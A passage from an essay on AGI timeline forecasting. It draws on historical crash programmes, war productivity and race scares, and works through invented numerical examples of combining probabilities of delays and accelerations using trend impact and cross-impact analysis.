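At this rate of decline, productivity would be about 9% lower in 1948 than in 1941. If it had kept growing at 3.05% a year, it would have been 24% higher, so the actual level was about 27% below the old trend. The old trend is a demanding comparison, since manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.49% a year even from 1949 to 1973. But productivity in 1948 was still 18% below a trend based on that slower rate.

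Field blames sudden changes in what factories made. Workers got much better at building each type of bomber or ship, but the lessons applied mostly to that type, and the country stopped making most of these products when the war ended. Shortages also led companies to hoard materials, and production kept stopping and starting. The economist Robert Gordon disagrees. He thinks the war raised American productivity permanently because manufacturers kept using what they had learned, since people don't forget how to produce efficiently.

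Field's evidence is a good reason to doubt that the war made manufacturing as a whole more efficient, but it is weaker evidence about the date of any particular invention. Some of the decline in manufacturing productivity may come from counting factories that had little use in peacetime, which is a real cost of mobilisation but doesn't mean that anyone lost knowledge. Productivity outside manufacturing grew during the same years.

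Gross and Sampat's result is consistent with this. A government can advance the technologies it chooses by taking people and materials from everything else. If it chose AI, AI researchers would be favoured, but they would still depend on chipmakers, builders and power companies that might be in the same position as the factories of 1942. Field also cites work finding that the American defence buildups of the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Reagan years lowered manufacturing productivity in their first years. This is another reason to expect a war's delays to come before its benefits.

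### Races against nobody

A race shock can speed up a programme even when the rival isn't racing. The scientists who urged Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. In June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale programme, partly because it needed the materials and workers elsewhere, but the Americans didn't know this and kept going. They continued even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

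After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By 1961 new intelligence showed that they had four, compared with about forty American ones. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the fear had been an illusion. The fear may have brought the American missile buildup forward by around five years. But the United States was already developing such missiles before Sputnik, so the scare probably did more to speed up their deployment than their invention.

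For an AGI forecast, the probability of a race shock therefore depends on what leaders believe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China starts a national AGI project, and an 80% chance that Washington notices if it does. Suppose also that if China doesn't start one, there is a 30% chance that Washington wrongly concludes that it has. The chance of an American race shock is then

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

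This is twice the chance of a Chinese project, and 60% of the shocks would be mistakes. Governments can also miss a real race. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years after the war.

### When crash programmes save years

The programmes that saved the most time had a known route to the goal. By May 1961 a person had orbited the Earth, and by July 1941 doctors had given penicillin to patients. The bomb is a less clear case. Roosevelt approved the programme more than a year before anyone produced a chain reaction, although physicists already understood the basic process. Cancer researchers started with much less knowledge. They did not discover until 1976, the year campaigners had hoped for a cure, that cancer-causing genes can come from the body's own normal genes.

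Trying several approaches at once also helped. The Manhattan Project pursued both uranium and plutonium, and when it found in 1944 that its first design for a plutonium bomb wouldn't work, it switched to another. In 2020, AstraZeneca paused its vaccine trial in September and Johnson & Johnson paused its own in October, but Pfizer still reported good results in November. Apollo mostly stuck to one plan for reaching the Moon, so a programme can succeed without trying many approaches if its staff understand the engineering well enough.

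The third condition is that money is the main constraint. Vaccine makers normally wait for trial results before building large production lines, because most candidates fail. Governments could save months by paying for doses in advance. More money could help Strategic Computing much less, because nobody knew which research would lead to machine intelligence.

Whether AGI has a known route is disputed. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it probably didn't, partly because no AI lab had a multibillion-dollar annual budget. They argued that the big technology companies would be investing far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach. Those companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so by that test the answer has changed. But investment only shows what investors believe, and the founders of the Fifth Generation project were confident too. Levin and Maas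 also suggested that human-level thinking might require undiscovered basic mechanisms, and higher spending doesn't rule that out.

A forecaster should make the same assumption about whether the route to AGI is known when setting a baseline and when estimating the effect of a crash programme. A forecaster whose baseline reaches AGI by extending the growth of compute has already assumed that the route is known, so they can't dismiss a crash programme on the grounds that the route is unknown. Someone who thinks a major idea is missing should have a later baseline and expect less from extra money until somebody finds that idea.

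Several companies are already developing frontier models in parallel. A national project that merged them might lose some of the variety in their approaches. If it put all its chips into one training run and the run failed, American companies outside the project might not have enough compute to try something different. Keeping several teams with different approaches would reduce this risk, but splitting the chips among them would lose some of the gain from pooling.

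A shortage of money is the condition that AGI development meets least well in 2026. AI companies already order chips and build data centres before they know whether revenue from the next model will cover the cost, the kind of risk that governments had to take on for vaccines. Chips, power and construction time are now tighter limits than money. To justify a forecast that extra money alone would bring AGI several years closer, a forecaster would need to expect private funding to run short well before AGI arrives.

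## Combining delays and boosts in one forecast

Once a forecaster has rough estimates of the chance, start date and size of each event that might delay or accelerate AGI, a spreadsheet is enough to combine them. Most mistakes happen before the arithmetic, when the forecaster counts the same event twice or treats connected events as independent.

Since the late 1970s, futurists have had a method for combining delays and boosts in one forecast, called trend impact analysis. *Applied Futurism* (Mills and Bishop, 2000), a study note for actuaries, describes it. The analyst extends a trend and asks experts which events would change it. For each event, the experts estimate the probability that it happens by each of several dates, how long it would take to have its first, largest and lasting effects, and how big the largest and lasting effects would be. A single entry can describe an event that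 pushes the trend first one way and then the other. In the note's sample entry, an event adds 15% after five years but leaves the trend 5% lower after ten.

### The procedure

For an AGI forecast, the steps are:

1. Fix the baseline and write down what it assumes about spending, government policy and war.
2. List each event once. If one entry is only a stage of another, merge them.
3. Give each event a chance, a start date and an effect. Ask separately how it could delay AGI and how it could bring AGI forward, even if one of the answers is "not at all".
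4. If events share a cause, or one makes another more likely, estimate their chances together.
5. Work out when AGI arrives in each combination of events, and weight each combination by its chance.
6. Publish the result with no events, with the delays only, and with both delays and boosts.

The first step is difficult when the baseline comes from experts rather than a trend. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, explains that an expert who gives a probability for an event may be treating it in isolation or already allowing for other events, so the forecaster has to ask which. For example, some participants in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) said their answers reflected the prospect of a race between the United States and China, or recent US government actions that had shortened timelines. A forecaster who used their dates as a baseline and then added a race shock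 would count part of the race twice.

The second step matters because every extra event can interact with all the others. With n events, there are n² − n questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The five delays in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast and the six boosts listed earlier would together need 110 answers. A list of 40 events would need 1,560, and Gordon says of such a list that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Two or three delays and one or two boosts are usually enough.

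### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The baseline puts AGI 2, 4, 6, 10 or 20 years away, with a 20% chance of each. Two of the five dates are within five years, so the chance of AGI within five years is 40%.

There is a 25% chance of a derailment that adds three years to the arrival date. AGI that was due in year 2 then arrives in year 5, which still meets the deadline, but AGI due in year 4 doesn't arrive until year 7. The chance of AGI within five years is therefore 20% with the derailment, and the forecast with delays only is

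0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%

There is also a 20% chance of a state mobilisation that makes progress 1.5 times as fast from year 1 onwards. For now, assume that it is independent of the derailment. AGI that was due in year T then arrives in year

1 + (T − 1) / 1.5

For instance, if AGI is due in year 6, five years of work remain after year 1. At the faster speed, that work takes about 3.3 years, so AGI arrives in year 4.3. If both events happen, the forecaster applies the speed-up first and then adds the three-year delay.

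| What happens | Chance | Due in year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 20 | AGI within 5 years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 60% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40% | 24 points |
| Derailment only | 20% | 5 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 23 | 20% | 4 points |
| Mobilisation only | 15% | 1.7 | 3 | 4.3 | 7 | 13.7 | 60% | 9 points |
| Both | 5% | 4.7 | 6 | 7.3 | 10 | 16.7 | 20% | 1 point |
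| Total | 100% | | | | | | | 38 points |

The forecast with both events is 38%, so the mobilisation restores three of the five points that the derailment removed. The whole gain comes from bringing forward AGI that was due in year 6. If the derailment also happens, that AGI doesn't arrive until year 7.3, and the mobilisation doesn't change the five-year forecast.

Applying the speed-up first assumes that the derailment is three years of standstill that faster work can't shorten, as a halt ordered by law might be. If the derailment instead destroys three years of work that someone has to redo, the mobilisation speeds up the repeated work too, so the forecaster should add the three years first. AGI due in year 4 would then move to year 7 and back to year 5, which raises the bottom row to 40% and the total to 39%.

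Using average delays instead of the table can miss the effect of a derailment. A 25% chance of losing three years is an average delay of nine months. Adding nine months to every date in the baseline gives 2.75, 4.75, 6.75 and so on, which leaves the chance of AGI within five years at 40%, the same as with no derailment. The basic form of trend impact analysis averages in this way, multiplying each event's probability by the size of its effect and adding up the results. Mills and Bishop also mention Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer draws the events at random thousands of times. These suit arrival dates better because they keep each possible future separate.

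Forecasters can include both delaying and accelerating adjustments in the same model runs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead adjusted the time between the automated coder and AI that matches top human experts. To allow for AI speeding up hardware design and production, he capped this time in each run at ten, five or two years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case the model omitted a bottleneck.

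### Which results to publish

The effect of the events depends on the deadline, so a forecaster should publish more than one.

| AGI within | No events | Derailment only | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| 5 years | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| 8 years | 60% | 55% | 59% |
| 10 years | 80% | 75% | 76% |
| 15 years | 80% | 80% | 83% |

The median is six years in all three columns because the baseline has only five possible dates. Publishing only the median would therefore suggest that the events change nothing. The forecast probability of AGI within fifteen years is higher with both events than with neither, because the mobilisation can bring AGI due in year 20 inside that deadline, while the derailment can't push AGI due in year 10 past it.

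Publishing the chances for each combination of events also helps. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. Readers can use the full table to answer some of these questions themselves. For example, if a mobilisation begins next year, only the bottom two combinations remain possible, and the chance of AGI within five years becomes 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%.

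### Events with a common cause

Aircraft engineers face a similar problem when failures aren't independent. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of an engine that bursts and sends debris into several other components. Multiplying those components' separate failure rates would far underestimate the chance that they all fail at once.

For AGI, a war could be such a common cause. Suppose the derailment triggers a mobilisation half the time, and there is a 10% chance of a mobilisation otherwise. The overall chance of a mobilisation is still 20% (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%), but more of that chance now falls in futures where the derailment happens.

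| What happens | Chance | AGI within 5 years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 67.5% | 40% | 27 points |
| Derailment only | 12.5% | 20% | 2.5 points |
| Mobilisation only | 7.5% | 60% | 4.5 points |
| Both | 12.5% | 20% | 2.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 36.5 points |

The mobilisation now adds 1.5 points instead of 3. This is because more than 60% of mobilisations now happen alongside a derailment and come too late to help, compared with a quarter when the events were independent.

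This result holds only if a mobilisation can't shorten the three lost years. If it can, the forecast is 39% whether or not the events are connected, because the mobilisation adds the same 20 points with or without a derailment. A forecaster who thinks a war would trigger a crash programme should therefore consider whether the programme could replace the lost chips during the war or would have to wait for new factories.

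Gordon gives a simple way to check that such estimates are consistent. If a mobilisation has a 20% chance overall and a derailment has a 25% chance, the chance of a mobilisation after a derailment can't be higher than 20/25, or 80%. If the forecaster puts it at 50%, the chance of a mobilisation without a derailment must be 10%. Estimates of 20% overall, 50% after a derailment and 20% without one are inconsistent, because the last two imply 27.5% overall.

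*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) proposes this kind of analysis, called cross-impact analysis, for important decisions at AI developers. But consistent estimates can still be wrong. Gordon calls it "unproved" that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones, and his method compares only two events at a time. It could miss how a war might trigger both a mobilisation and a depression that leaves the government unable to afford the mobilisation.

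### A boost that starts too late

Now suppose the events are independent again but the mobilisation starts only in year 4. AGI that was due in year 2 or year 4 has already arrived. AGI due in year 6 has two years of work left, which now takes 16 months, so it arrives in year 5.3 and misses the deadline. The mobilisation therefore leaves the forecast at 35%.

A start in year 3 would have brought the same AGI forward to exactly year 5, giving a forecast of 38%. The drop is sudden because the baseline is coarse. With a smoother baseline, the benefit would shrink gradually as the start moved later. The late mobilisation still raises the chance of AGI within eight years from 55% to 58%. Since governments may well wait until AGI looks close, a forecaster should test a late start before publishing.

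### Common errors

A forecaster can check for double counting by re-estimating the no-events forecast as if the boost were impossible. If the new estimate is lower than the published figure, the baseline already included the boost. In the example, a forecaster whose 40% already allowed for a mobilisation would count the programme twice and raise the 35% by three points too many.

A forecaster who splits a two-way shock into two independent events gets the chance of both happening wrong. In the first table, that chance is 5%, which is 25% times 20%. It should be higher if the forecaster's explanation is that the derailment often causes the mobilisation. In the example, the split gives 38% instead of 36.5%.

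Forecasters shouldn't add a boost simply because a list of delays looks unfair. To cancel the derailment in the example, an independent mobilisation would need a chance of one in three. In general, cancelling a derailment with chance q takes a mobilisation with chance q / (1 − q), so at q = 50% the mobilisation would have to be certain. Raising the estimated chance of a derailment doesn't make governments more likely to mobilise, so the estimated chance of a mobilisation shouldn't automatically rise too. If a forecast with both events matches the baseline exactly, that is a reason to ask where the boost's probability came from. A forecaster who has looked for boosts and found no good evidence for any should leave them out and say so.

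Another shortcut is to assume that boosts and delays are the same size. In the example, the mobilisation saves a third of the time left after year 1. This is four months if AGI is two years away, three years if it is ten years away, and more than six if it is twenty. A forecaster who used a fixed saving of three years would conclude that AGI due in year 2 arrived a year ago. Impossible dates like this are easy to spot in a table, but not if the forecaster looks only at the final percentage. The fixed saving would give a 60% chance of AGI within three years in futures with only a mobilisation, instead of the correct 40%.

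A boost that starts after AGI has arrived can produce equally strange results. If the boost starts in year 4, the speed-up formula is 4 + (T − 4) / 1.5. For AGI due in year 2, this gives 2.7, which wrongly implies that a later crash programme delays AGI by eight months. The formula works only when AGI is due after the boost starts. People who don't use a formula can make the same mistake if they add a few points to the probability of AGI by some deadline for "a government project at some stage", when the project would start after that deadline.

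### Widening the distribution instead

Some forecasters would rather give more probability to both very early and very late dates than list events.

They have good reasons. Mills and Bishop admit that the list in a trend impact analysis is "certainly incomplete" and that its probabilities, timing and effects are hard to get right. In a talk that the National Academies summarised, the mathematician John Casti said most people accept that surprises happen, but each particular surprise seems unlikely. If every specific event looks unlikely, a list may leave out most of the ways the future could depart from the trend. Bishop adds in *Framework Forecasting* that the baseline becomes less probable the further ahead one looks. These are arguments rather than evidence that wider forecasts turn out to be more accurate.

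According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), early scenario planners at Shell and elsewhere were adamant that nobody should ever assign probabilities to scenarios. That may suit a company preparing for several futures, but someone who has to publish a chance of AGI within five years has to use numbers. If they leave out a war or a crash programme, it has no effect on the forecast unless the baseline or a wider distribution already allows for it.

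Widening isn't neutral either. Suppose the forecaster in the example ignores both events and widens the baseline, with a 25% chance that AGI takes half as long as expected and a 25% chance that it takes twice as long. The chance of AGI within five years is then

0.25 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 45%

Widening raises the forecast by five points, whereas listing the two events lowered it by two. The median is still six years, and the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 80% to 75%. Because of the shape of the baseline, widening raises the chance of AGI by early deadlines and lowers it for some later ones, so it can't replace a list of mostly delays.

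Many allowances for the unknown also widen the forecast unevenly. In August 2026, Lifland and Halstead each allowed for unknown problems, and both allowances moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder later. This may be reasonable, since Lifland had moved a previous forecast later in the same way and now thinks the later date was closer to the truth. But an allowance that only moves the forecast later works like an unnamed derailment, so it should be counted as a delay.

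The main disadvantage of widening is that it gives forecasters little help in updating when an event happens. If the derailment in the example began tomorrow, the table would show that the chance of AGI within five years had dropped to 20%, but the widened forecast would give no new figure. An essay on Metaculus argues more broadly that any sufficiently long-range forecast is really a forecast of extraordinary events, such as nuclear war. If so, a forecaster who leaves out such events omits the most important part of the question.

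Widening is the better choice when the forecaster doubts the trend or the model more than they worry about any particular event, or when the forecast covers several decades and there are too many possible events to list. It is also more honest than inventing a probability the forecaster couldn't defend. Listing works better for deadlines within about ten years, when one or two large events matter most and readers need to know how the forecast would change if those events happened.

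A forecaster can also do both, widening the baseline to cover unnamed surprises and adding separate entries for the few events that deserve them. The extra width then has to exclude those events, or the forecast counts them twice. In the example, this combined method gives a 45% chance of AGI within five years with no events, about 39% with only the derailment and about 40% with both events.
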